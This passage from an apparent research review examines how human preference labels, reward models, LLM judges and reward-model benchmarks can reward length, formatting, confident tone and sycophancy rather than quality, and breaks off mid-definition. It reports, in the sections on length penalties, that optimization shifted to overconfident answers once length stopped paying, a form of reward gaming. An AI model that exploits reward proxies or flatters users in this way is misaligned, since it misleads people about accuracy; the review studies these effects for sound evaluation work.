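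| Human labels | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agree on the better answer | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most raters call a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Raters disagree | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Raters disagree sharply | 76.0% | 65.0% |

A judge may be right to pick a winner when raters disagree, since three of four may have favored it, but judges consistently favor some policies over others that are just as defensible. When raters disagreed about a pair in which one answer complied and the other refused, the judge favored the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Zhang and colleagues also used a reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an LLM judge. In 21 of them, the disagreement was about whether to comply, and the judge always preferred compliance. In six others, a model asked the user to clarify a vague request, and it lost five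 times. An assistant designed to ask for clarification would therefore get a lower score.

Later work on text labelling suggests that repeated judgments can reveal uncertainty that a single verdict doesn't show. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that LLMs disagreed with one another more on texts that divided people, and that most models' verdicts on those texts were also more sensitive to small changes in the prompt. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that disagreement among human raters was a better predictor of how well LLMs matched them than the raters' demographics were. Running several LLM judges or prompts may therefore be a cheap way to find contested pairs, though neither study tested this on preferences between answers.

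### Model the raters or rewrite the instruction

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that personalization may be appropriate if raters disagree because they hold different values, but that the developer should fix the question if raters understood it differently. In the diabetes example, the developer could ask for separate ratings of information and support. If raters then agree on both, they saw the same qualities in the answers and differed only in what they called helpful.

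In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied DICES-350, a dataset in which 123 people judged the safety of a chatbot's responses in 350 conversations. They used a language model to list what each conversation contained, fitted simple rules that predicted each rater's labels, and compared those rules with rules fitted to expert labels. Some raters had marked a conversation as unsafe because the user behaved badly, although the task was to judge only the response. These raters needed clearer instructions, because a reward model personalized to them would learn to penalize safe replies to abusive users.

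Other disagreements looked more like differences in values. When a user claimed that the Earth was flat, the chatbot replied kindly and changed the subject. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Clearer wording could make everyone apply the same rule here, but it would hide the groups' disagreement about what the rule should be. Oesterling and colleagues treat such group differences as descriptive and warn against using them to predict what an individual will think.

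Vague user requests are a separate problem. Defining "helpful" won't settle what the PostgreSQL user wanted, although the instructions could specify whether raters should reward a guess or a clarifying question. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also reports repeatedly encountering ambiguous pairs, and it credits clear annotation protocols for part of its reward models' improvement. Its team verified and restructured the data as well, so the gain can't be attributed to the instructions alone.

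### Data that can tell readings from values

The test for DIF needs several questions about the same construct and a record of which rater gave which label. Interviewers can also ask raters to explain "helpful" in their own words or to think aloud while they compare two answers. Oesterling and colleagues caution that people often can't report accurately how they decided, so it's safer to check an explanation against the rater's other choices. A developer can also give a random half of the raters a more precise instruction. If the disagreement shrinks only in that half, the original wording contributed to it.

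Letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable can also reveal differences that a forced choice hides. Suppose 60% of raters pick B over A when they have to choose. It might be that 60% accept only B and 40% only A. Or 20% might accept only B, 20% only A, and 60% either one, two thirds of whom pick B when forced to choose. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that separates differences in interpretation from lapses of attention and from the effect of having to pick one option. In a test with five LLMs rating toxicity, the usual validation method selected a judge that performed up to 34% worse than the one selected after accounting for multiple reasonable ratings.

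Few public datasets meet these requirements. Zhang and colleagues released the individual labels for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which previously came only in aggregated form. These show who was outvoted but not why. Datasets on harm and hate tend to record more, including the DIVE collection of AI-generated images described in *Whose View of Safety?* (2025):

| Dataset | Questions | Information about raters |
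|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | Ten about how hateful a comment is | Includes racial identity |
| DICES-350 | Overall safety, plus specific harms such as bias | Gender, age, education, race or ethnicity |
| DIVE | Harm to self, harm to others, and why | Demographics, plus 1,723 free-text responses |
| PluriHarms | One harm rating per prompt | Demographic and psychological traits |

Only the ten hate speech questions form a scale for a single construct. The specific harms in DICES-350 are different constructs, so a group that is stricter about bias than about profanity may simply care more about bias. PluriHarms has detailed information about its raters but only one question. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower harm ratings, and that traits had different effects in combination. Those raters might hold different values, set a higher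 bar for every prompt, or understand "harmful" more narrowly.

Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, built an instrument for measuring how people judge hate speech. They collected 98 definitions of the term, interviewed seven researchers, and had ten experts help write and review 39 statements, such as "This post encourages violence." They then asked 170 people to judge posts with these statements and used factor analysis to compare groups of raters. Raters' age and personality were related to their judgments. Each survey used only one hateful and one neutral post, so the results may not hold for other material. Nobody appears to have built a comparable instrument for the helpfulness of an assistant's answers.

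### When the reading is itself a value judgment

Some disagreements arise only because raters read a text differently, not because their values differ. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) gives an example in which 100 people judged whether a statement that technological advances come in waves implies that advances in electronics also come in waves. Eighty-two said it did, 17 were neutral and one saw a contradiction. They differed over how electronics relates to technology in general.

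"Harmful" is harder to define. MultiPref raters disagreed over answers to a question about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. Someone who considers any physical punishment cruel will naturally count a list of mild methods as harmful. Her reading of the word follows from her view of how people should treat animals, so a more precise definition would have to accept or reject that view. Oesterling and colleagues make the same point about a principle that asks an assistant to encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Anyone who clarifies it has to decide whose understanding of those values takes precedence.

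This objection limits the distinction but doesn't make it useless. A rater who overlooked the instruction to judge only the chatbot's response would probably admit the mistake, and she could correct it without giving up a moral view. For contested words, the developer has to choose a definition and take responsibility for it. Even then, raters may not fully adopt it. Sang and Stanton cite a study in which seeing Twitter's definition of hateful conduct moved raters' opinions only partway towards it, and agreement among raters stayed very low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29).

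Developers could keep more information by asking raters both whether an answer breaks the written rule and whether they personally consider it harmful. If raters agree about the rule but not about the harm, the rule is probably clear and their values differ. If they disagree about the rule as well, the wording may be vague, or their values may be affecting how they read it.

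## Length, confidence and format: what raters reward besides quality

Raters who agree on what "helpful" means may still all prefer longer answers. As with B's reassuring tone in the medicine example, this preference is an artifact if the labels are meant to measure correctness, but part of the construct if they are meant to measure what readers like. The labels look the same in both cases, so finding that longer answers win doesn't show whether the preference is an artifact.

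### A test for artifacts

A developer can settle it with the editing experiment that the causal account of validity calls for, plus an independent check on the construct:

1. Decide what the labels should measure.
2. Write two versions of an answer that have the same content but differ in one feature, such as length.
3. Find out, without relying on the raters, whether the versions differ on the construct.
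4. Have raters choose between them.

| | Raters favor one version | Raters have no preference |
|---|---|---|
| The construct differs | The labels track it, if raters favor the better version | Raters miss a real difference |
| The construct is the same | The feature is an artifact | The feature does no harm |

Suppose one answer gives three benefits of exercise in a sentence, and another gives the same three in a numbered list. Both are equally correct, so if 70% of raters choose the list, format has biased the labels as a measure of correctness. If the developer wants to measure ease of reading instead, they could check the labels independently by timing how long people take to find a particular benefit in each version. If people find it faster in the list, the same 70% is evidence that the labels measure ease of reading.

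Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, define a similar idea statistically. They call a feature $\phi_i$ spurious if the expected true reward

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) \mid x, \phi_j(x,y) \text{ for all } j \neq i\big]$$

does not depend on $\phi_i$. Here $R(x,y)$ is the true reward of answer $y$ to question $x$, and the $\phi_j$ are the answer's other features. If length is spurious, someone who already knows the question and the other features learns nothing more about quality from the length. The definition applies to a particular set of answers. Length might be spurious among complete answers but relevant in a set where the short ones leave out steps.

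### Confident answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave an early demonstration that raters reward things besides quality, even when they judge factual accuracy, which leaves little room for taste. They asked crowdworkers whether news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by five language models contained factual errors, and told them to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. The models had been instructed to be authoritative and persuasive in some answers, cautious and uncertain in others, and to use complex or simple language in others still. The crowdworkers never saw these instructions.

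The researchers checked a subset of 300 answers themselves. These are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers thought the assertive answers had the fewest errors, while the researchers found the most errors in them. The crowdworkers flagged errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate in assertive ones.

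The instructions changed more than tone, since cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. Comparing the crowdworkers' three figures alone would therefore prove little. The researchers' own checks make the result informative, although they knew the hypothesis and had only about 60 answers for each instruction. With so few answers, the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be chance, but the difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large for that.

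Complexity had less effect on the crowdworkers than on the researchers. The crowdworkers found errors in 5.1% of the simple answers and 4.4% of the complex ones, while the researchers found errors in 25.0% and 18.6%, respectively.

The crowdworkers also had trouble judging factual accuracy separately from other qualities. When Hosking and colleagues paired a question with an answer to a different question, the crowdworkers marked the answer as less factual, although they were instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. A halo effect from a bad first impression could explain this.

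Other crowdworkers rated overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive a third group found the answers. This is weaker evidence of an artifact, because good answers may also sound more assured. But in a related experiment with 900 outputs, factual errors lowered the overall ratings much less than refusals did. A developer who collected only overall ratings would learn little about accuracy and could not tell when raters had missed errors because an answer sounded confident.

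### What a dataset can measure and what raters express

Unlike Hosking and colleagues, who chose the features they tested, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for features without choosing them in advance. They separate measurable preferences, the ways the two answers in a pair differ, from expressed preferences, the differences that predict raters' choices. If both answers in every pair have the same tone, the labels can't show whether raters prefer one tone to another.

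Their method has three steps:

1. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each input with a few features from a fixed set, learns to reconstruct these differences. It has 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
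2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes how the answers differ, for instance that one uses emojis. Another model applies the description to 300 new pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if the results correlate significantly with its values.
3. A logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to the labels, with the difference in word count, $\ell$, held constant:

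$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$, and $\beta_j$ is its weight. Only the third step uses the labels, so a developer can run the first two before paying any raters.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The features captured about two thirds of a reward model's advantage over guessing. In one dataset where raters had explained their choices, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

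What the preference datasets PRISM and Community Alignment could measure depended largely on how developers produced the answers. Raters for both received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from one model that researchers had prompted to express diverse values, and they differed more in content.

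The expressed preferences often conflicted:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Complies with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

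Flippant jokes raised an answer's predicted win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Each group of raters may be reporting its tastes accurately, but developers often mix such datasets, and a reward model trained on the mixture has to fit opposite tastes with one score.

The Arena result shows why a developer needs to specify which construct preference labels are meant to measure. Movva and colleagues read pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found that the refusing model had usually been right to refuse a toxic request, but visitors overwhelmingly chose the other answer. Their votes are good evidence of what they wanted from the site, but not of how an assistant should handle such requests.

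A reward model can learn the wrong preference from valid labels. Community Alignment's raters may have been right to reject answers that brought up sustainability, because the examples suggest it was irrelevant to the questions. Hostility to environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these labels could still learn to penalize sustainability when someone asks about it.

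These results are correlations. The regression controls for length but not accuracy, so the 19-point advantage for formatting on Arena may arise partly because answers with headings were also better. Separating the effect of formatting from that of answer quality requires an experiment.

### Artifacts in the labels and artifacts in the reward model

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran such an experiment on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user (sycophancy) and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Both versions in each pair were therefore rewrites, which helps cancel any quirks that rewriting introduces. Three people judged each pair by majority vote. The researchers then scored the pairs with four reward models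 trained on the same preference data.

The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs. On average, the added features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a positive correlation with a reward model's (+0.36).

Comparing the edited pairs with the reward models' training data helps show where each preference came from. The preference for lists was already in the labels, where raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer in a pair had one. In the edited pairs, the reward models scored the answer with a list higher 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often. The models were reproducing a human preference, which is an artifact if the labels should measure correctness but may not be if they should measure readability.

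The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for the human majority. The correlation between length and human choices was about the same in a sample of 2,500 training pairs as in the edited pairs, so the labels don't obviously explain why the models favored longer answers. Longer answers in the training data may have had other qualities that raters liked, and the models may have learned to reward length instead.

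The reward models did not reproduce people's dislike of needless jargon. In the training pairs where only one answer had jargon, raters had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time, perhaps because technical terms often accompany real expertise. In the edited pairs, where the jargon added nothing, people chose the answer with jargon only 20.9% of the time. The reward models scored it higher 47.5% of the time, which is close to chance.

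The edits sometimes changed more than the intended feature. In one published example, the short answer is that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long answer also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, so it adds facts and technical language as well as length. Vagueness is not a surface feature, because replacing specific claims with general ones removes content. People who rated vague answers lower were responding to quality, and reward models that favored vague answers were failing to detect it. The researchers themselves were the raters for this feature.

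Human verdicts on some features were also noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues' agreement rates imply that all three raters made the same choice on only about 16% of the length pairs that produced a majority, although some of the dissenting votes may have been ties. If the raters had chosen between the two responses at random, all three would have agreed 25% of the time. The corresponding figure for vagueness is about 57%. Part of the 39.4% conflict rate must therefore come from unstable verdicts. But noise can't explain the result for length, because random choices would have pulled the human figure of 33.7% towards 50% and made people look more like the models.

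Developers can also look through ordinary votes for cases where length and preference conflict. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects Arena votes in which people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that always picks the longer answer gets all of these pairs wrong. A fair test would also need pairs in which people chose the longer answer, because otherwise a model that always picks the shorter one would get a perfect score.

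### Changing the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds edited examples to the training data. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward model to score the original chosen answer above this new version. The average conflict with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the effect depended on the feature:

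| Feature | Change in conflict with people (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the first two changes are clearly larger than chance would produce. The small increases for sycophancy and lists still make sense, because in every new example the answer with the feature loses. The reward models had already matched people on lists and had chosen sycophantic answers less often than people did, so the new examples pushed them too far. A developer should compare the model with people before correcting it. The models' average scores on RewardBench barely changed, so that benchmark would not have shown the improvements or the overcorrections.

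Relabeling changes the recorded choice instead of the answers. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the resulting data. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a later version of the benchmark, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Accuracy on the other questions showed no clear change.

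This is strong evidence that the model had learned to favor unsafe answers from a small number of votes, but not that the new labels are a better measure of preferences. Reversing a label replaces a visitor's actual choice with the developer's safety policy. Training on the reversed labels is reasonable, provided the developer no longer describes the data as what users prefer.

A developer can also penalize a feature during reinforcement learning. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a public reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token, the unit of text that models process. The answers became shorter, as intended, but their expressed confidence rose, and accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change.

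Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution: once the model can no longer gain reward through length, optimization exploits a related feature. A more direct explanation may be that hedges add words, so a length penalty encourages the model to drop them. Either way, the penalty led to overconfident answers. A check on a fixed set of answers would have missed this problem, because the overconfident answers did not exist until training produced them. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published remedies and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere or overcorrecting.

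### Controlling for style

Statistical control leaves the labels alone and adjusts the scores. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced it to the site's model ranking in 2024. Their method adds differences in style to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f \Delta_f$$

$\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two language models. $\Delta_f$ is how much more of feature $f$ the first model's answer has than the second's, and $\gamma_f$ is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The adjusted ranking uses only the $\beta$ values.

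Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied this approach to 137,113 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. With five formatting features in the statistical model, an answer one standard deviation ahead in its use of bold text had 19% higher odds of winning. If a language model won 60% of its votes and always had this advantage, with no other difference in style, its win rate after controlling for style would be about 56%.

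The adjustment can change rankings substantially. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, it moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. In the research data, controlling for length and language as well as formatting moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

The main objection to style control is that it can remove credit for real quality. If a model that understands a question better also organizes its answer more clearly, adjusting for formatting removes some of the credit for that understanding. Adjusting for length raises the same problem, since a longer answer may be more complete. On Compar:IA, models with higher unadjusted ratings used more formatting (a correlation of 0.60), which could be because formatting itself wins votes or because better models format more. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) later added a control for sentiment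 and acknowledged that positive answers might also be better ones.

Controlling for style doesn't appear to bring the rankings closer to tests of capability that don't use votes. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven such benchmarks and found slightly lower agreement on all seven after controlling for formatting, though every difference was within the margin of error. For the broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation fell from 0.717 to 0.703, and to 0.635 with the full set of controls. Agreement should have risen if style control removed only bias, so the evidence so far gives no reason to treat the adjusted ranking as a better measure of capability.

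If a ranking is meant to show what people like, removing the effect of style may be a mistake in principle. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) used more than 115,000 Arena votes to estimate preferences for style while holding accuracy constant, with accuracy scored from 0 to 10 by an LLM judge. When two answers were equally accurate, one that was a standard deviation longer won 60% of the time. An answer that scored 10 for accuracy won 57% of the time against one that scored 7, and an answer that scored 7 won 73% of the time against one that scored 3. Modest differences in length affected votes about as much as modest differences in accuracy, and serious errors affected them more.

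Tastes also varied. The average user slightly favored answers with tables, but an estimated 42% of users preferred answers without them. An estimated 46% preferred answers without emoji, and 9% preferred shorter answers. Style control normally gives each feature one weight for all users, so it would adjust the votes of someone who dislikes tables as if she liked them. Fradkin and colleagues treated each vote as independent, so some of this variation may come from the same person wanting different things on different days. Some of the effect of length may also reflect more complete content, which an accuracy score doesn't fully capture.

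Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that sites publish the raw and adjusted rankings side by side and randomly vary the formatting of answers with identical content. In their data, bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning when visitors voted after a single exchange, but only 7% higher odds after several. Visitors may rely less on formatting once they have seen more of what a model can do. But they choose whether to continue a conversation, so those who do may differ from those who vote after one exchange.

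## Whether benchmarks and judges track quality or surface cues

In most well-known reward model benchmarks, developers pair an answer that should be good with one that should be bad and label them accordingly, without relying on votes. This keeps raters' tastes mostly out of the labels, but the process that makes an answer good or bad often also changes how it looks. A reward model could then pick the right answer by its appearance without judging its quality.

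### Where the labels come from

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 pairs of chosen and rejected answers, mostly from existing datasets. In 100 of the chat pairs, GPT-4 Turbo wrote every chosen answer and Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, wrote every rejected one. In another 105, GPT-4 had given the chosen answer a higher score. For dangerous and offensive requests, the chosen answer is a refusal and the rejected one comes from a model without safety restrictions. The code pairs contrast a working program with a buggy version, and the math pairs a reference solution with a model's incorrect attempt.

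The researchers checked pairs by hand and dropped faulty ones, including about 10% of the answers that GPT-4 had scored. But for most pairs they were confirming an existing label, which is a weaker test than choosing the better answer without seeing the label. Where GPT-4's scores were close, the answers differed mostly in style, and the researchers kept its ranking if there was some reason for it.

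*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) takes about 70% of its 1,865 prompts from unpublished conversations with real users and usually pairs each prompt with one correct answer and three incorrect ones. The source of the labels depends on the domain. Two language models must agree on whether an answer is factually accurate, a program checks whether it follows an instruction such as avoiding the letter u, and people verify every math sample. In the largest domain, Focus, a language model slightly rewrites the user's request, and answers to the rewritten request count as wrong. The researchers verified this method but not each answer, so a Focus label records which request the model was given.

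Two other benchmarks mostly take both answers from the same model, so a judge can't score well by recognizing the stronger model's style. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors into its chat answers, and annotators confirmed the errors. For math and code, the researchers sampled several answers and used known solutions or software tests to pick one correct and one incorrect answer.

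Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* from 350 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect GPT-4o answer to the same difficult question. Their automatic checker had marked some correct answers as wrong because of small formatting mistakes, which would have let a judge spot the "wrong" answer by its format. They had a second model check the solutions and removed answers on which it disagreed with the checker.

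The labels in MT-Bench are about 3,000 votes from experts who compared models' answers to 80 two-part questions. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote the questions and collected the votes for *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*.

### Guessing the labels without reading the question

Preference labels based on which model wrote each answer can be correct and still make a poor test. GPT-4 Turbo's answers are probably better than Alpaca 7B's in nearly every pair, but a reward model can pick the better answer by recognizing GPT-4 Turbo's layout, without assessing quality.

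Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured how often surface-only predictors could guess a benchmark's labels. The predictors never see the question. One sees only an answer's length, another sees ten features such as punctuation, line breaks and hedging words, and a third sees sequences of three to five characters. Each learns from part of the benchmark's labels and predicts the rest. The best predictor's agreement with the labels, $a_{\text{surface}}$, is then subtracted from the human ceiling, $a_{\text{human}}$, to give what Chen and colleagues call validation power:

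$$VP = a_{\text{human}} - a_{\text{surface}}$$

Suppose people agree with the labels of two benchmarks 80% of the time, and an LLM judge scores 76% on both. If a predictor that uses only surface cues scores 55% on the first benchmark, the judge must be using more than those cues. If the predictor scores 75% on the second, the judge's 76% is almost no evidence that the judge can recognize quality.

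| Benchmark | Main source of labels | Pairs | Surface-only predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | How the answers were produced, plus manual checks | 2,985 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Varies by domain | 5,926 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | Inserted errors, answer checkers, refusals | 3,981 | 54.7% |
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 2,575 | 67.4% |

Guessing would give 50% agreement. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the labels and retrained the predictors, agreement was at most about 51%, so even RM-Bench's small excess over 50% is unlikely to be chance. The worst case was a dataset some of the same researchers had built earlier, in which the label depended entirely on how the answer was generated. A surface-only predictor was right on 99.6% of those pairs.

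Chen and colleagues don't give a human ceiling for the four public benchmarks, so the table has only half of what we need to calculate validation power. We can estimate the ceiling roughly for MT-Bench, where Zheng and colleagues report that people agreed with one another slightly more than 80% of the time. With a ceiling of 80%, validation power is about 13 percentage points. If all pairs are equally hard and raters' errors are independent, a perfect judge could match a single rater's votes 89% of the time, and validation power would be about 21 points. In either case, surface features cover much of the distance between chance and the ceiling.

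Human votes were the easiest labels to guess, which is surprising because no generation process fixed them in advance. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may largely be voting for length, or that their own account of where surface cues come from is incomplete. The predictors may instead have learned to recognize models. MT-Bench compares models of very different strength, from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, and the same few models answer all 80 questions. A predictor that recognized GPT-4's punctuation and phrasing could guess that it won, even if voters had judged only accuracy.

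Chen and colleagues also argue that these benchmarks look much safer when a predictor sees one answer at a time than when it sees a pair. That contrast comes largely from comparing different units. They compare MT-Bench's single-answer figure of 0.30, which is corrected for chance, with its uncorrected paired accuracy of 67.4%. With the same correction, the paired figure is 0.35. For RewardBench and RM-Bench, the paired figures are lower than the single-answer ones.

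### How RewardBench's length control reversed the cue

Lambert and colleagues knew that reward models tend to favor long answers, so they aimed for chosen answers about as long as the rejected ones, or shorter. They checked average lengths in each subset, and in one, the chosen answers averaged 1,790 characters and the rejected ones 1,774.

Equal average lengths don't guarantee that length is uninformative within pairs, and across the whole benchmark the control reversed the length cue instead of removing it. Chen and colleagues found that the chosen answer was longer in only 40.3% of pairs. They conclude that always choosing the shorter answer is right on 59.7%, so a reward model that only favored shorter answers would beat chance on a benchmark meant to guard against length bias.

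The 59.7% may be too high because it doesn't account for pairs of equal length. About a third of RewardBench is code pairs, and Lambert and colleagues note that many of these differ by only one or two tokens. If half the code pairs were equally long and the rule's choices on them were random, it would be right on only 51.5% of the benchmark. The surface-only predictor's 62.4% doesn't depend on how ties are counted, but length might contribute less to it than Chen and colleagues suggest.

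Other cues could account for much of it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that in RewardBench's math pairs, the chosen answers put the result in a LaTeX box and the rejected ones put it after the heading "# Answer". If all 447 math pairs follow this pattern, a program that looked for the box and guessed on everything else would be right on 57.5% of the benchmark. Refusals are another cue, since the refusal or harmless answer is correct in 490 safety pairs and the refusal is wrong in 250. A program that used the box for math, always chose the refusal for safety, and guessed on the rest could reach about 61.5% without measuring length.

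Whether a reward model prefers long or short answers also affects how to interpret its RewardBench score. In the reward model training data that *RRM* (2024) examined, about 60% of chosen answers were longer than the rejected ones. A model that learned to prefer length from such data would be at a disadvantage on RewardBench, so a high score from it would be better evidence of quality than the same score from a model that prefers short answers.

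### Why crossing styles works better

RM-Bench has three versions of every right and wrong answer: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with headings and other formatting. Pairing each right version with each wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In three of them the right answer has the more elaborate style, in three the wrong answer does, and in three the styles match. Style alone can't predict the label across all nine comparisons, because a reward model that always picked the more elaborate style, or always the plainer one, and guessed when the styles matched would be right 50% of the time.

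Chen and colleagues credit this design for RM-Bench's low score of 54.7% and recommend that others copy it. But their audit may not have tested the crossing itself. It used 3,981 pairs, three for each of RM-Bench's 1,327 prompts, which suggests that they compared only answers in matching styles. If so, the low score reflects how similar GPT-4o's right and wrong answers look when style is held constant. The answers still differ in length in Liu and colleagues' chat data, where the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and the detailed right ones 351, possibly because inserting errors adds text.

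The crossing protects a benchmark only if developers use all the comparisons. Liu and colleagues also report "hard" accuracy, which covers the three comparisons where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. *BiasReducer* tests its remedy for bias on only these RM-Bench comparisons, along with two other benchmarks. The hard comparisons have the same weakness as its Arena votes, since a model that always chose the plainer answer would get a perfect score.

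### Do good reward models use the cues?

The audit shows that surface cues are available, but it does not show that reward models use them. Its predictors learned from the benchmark's own labels, which a reward model should never have seen. Chen and colleagues tried testing a predictor trained on one dataset on another, which was possible for only two combinations. Chance-corrected agreement fell to 0.157 and 0.109, so most of what the predictor had learned was specific to one dataset.

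The cues the predictors found are also unlikely to explain high scores. Wang and colleagues report that the best reward models had already passed 95% on RewardBench by 2025. The surface-only predictor is wrong on 37.6% of the pairs, so a reward model that is right on 95% of them must be right on at least 87% of those where the predictor fails. A preference for short answers could not explain that, though subtler cues might, since the predictors are deliberately simple. But a slight preference for the right format could produce a gap of two or three points between reward models.

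Surface features can also be part of quality. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of long answers, short answers are more common among the rejected ones. The researchers argue that this need not be a bias, because detail matters in long-form writing and longer answers often contain more useful information. That is reasonable, but large proprietary models wrote many of the chosen answers and smaller models wrote most of the rejected ones, so length, detail and model identity vary together. If the benchmark had low validation power, its labels could still be right, but agreement with them couldn't distinguish a judge that rewards detail from one that rewards length.

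Showing that a model uses a cue requires changing the cue and seeing how the model responds. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum physics. It gave 4.47 to a version that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement", and 4.66 when that wrong version also had an extra clause at the end. The error barely lowered the score, and the added length more than made up for it. Across the hard comparisons in their benchmark, a leading reward model of 2024 was right only 46.6% of the time.

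Models used as judges differ greatly in how easily length misleads them. Zheng and colleagues tested three models, all now old, on 23 answers containing numbered lists. They put a reworded copy of each list before the original, which made the answer longer without adding information. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 did so in two.

Researchers can also remove a cue's influence by comparing only outputs that closely match on it. *reWordBench* (2025) uses an LLM judge that might favor length to compare outputs selected or trained with two kinds of reward model. Among pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens, outputs obtained with the paper's new reward model still won 58%, 57% and 52% of comparisons in three settings. Each setting had only 100 to 250 comparisons, so the 52% is indistinguishable from a tie, but length can hardly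 explain the other two results.

Benchmark developers could routinely check for reliance on surface cues by reporting accuracy separately for pairs that a surface-only predictor gets right and pairs it gets wrong. On RewardBench, an overall accuracy of 85% could mean 85% on both groups, or 95% when surface cues point to the right answer and 68% when they point to the wrong one. The second group may also contain harder questions, so a gap would justify an editing experiment but wouldn't prove bias.

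### When the meaning changes and the verdict doesn't

Even a judge that ignores every surface cue may not notice a real difference in quality. Chen and colleagues therefore test LLM judges with two kinds of edit. Some change only an answer's surface, so the verdict $J(x)$ should stay the same. Others change the construct, so the verdict should change. Writing $Tx$ for the edited version of text $x$, they define invariance $S$ and sensitivity $R$ as

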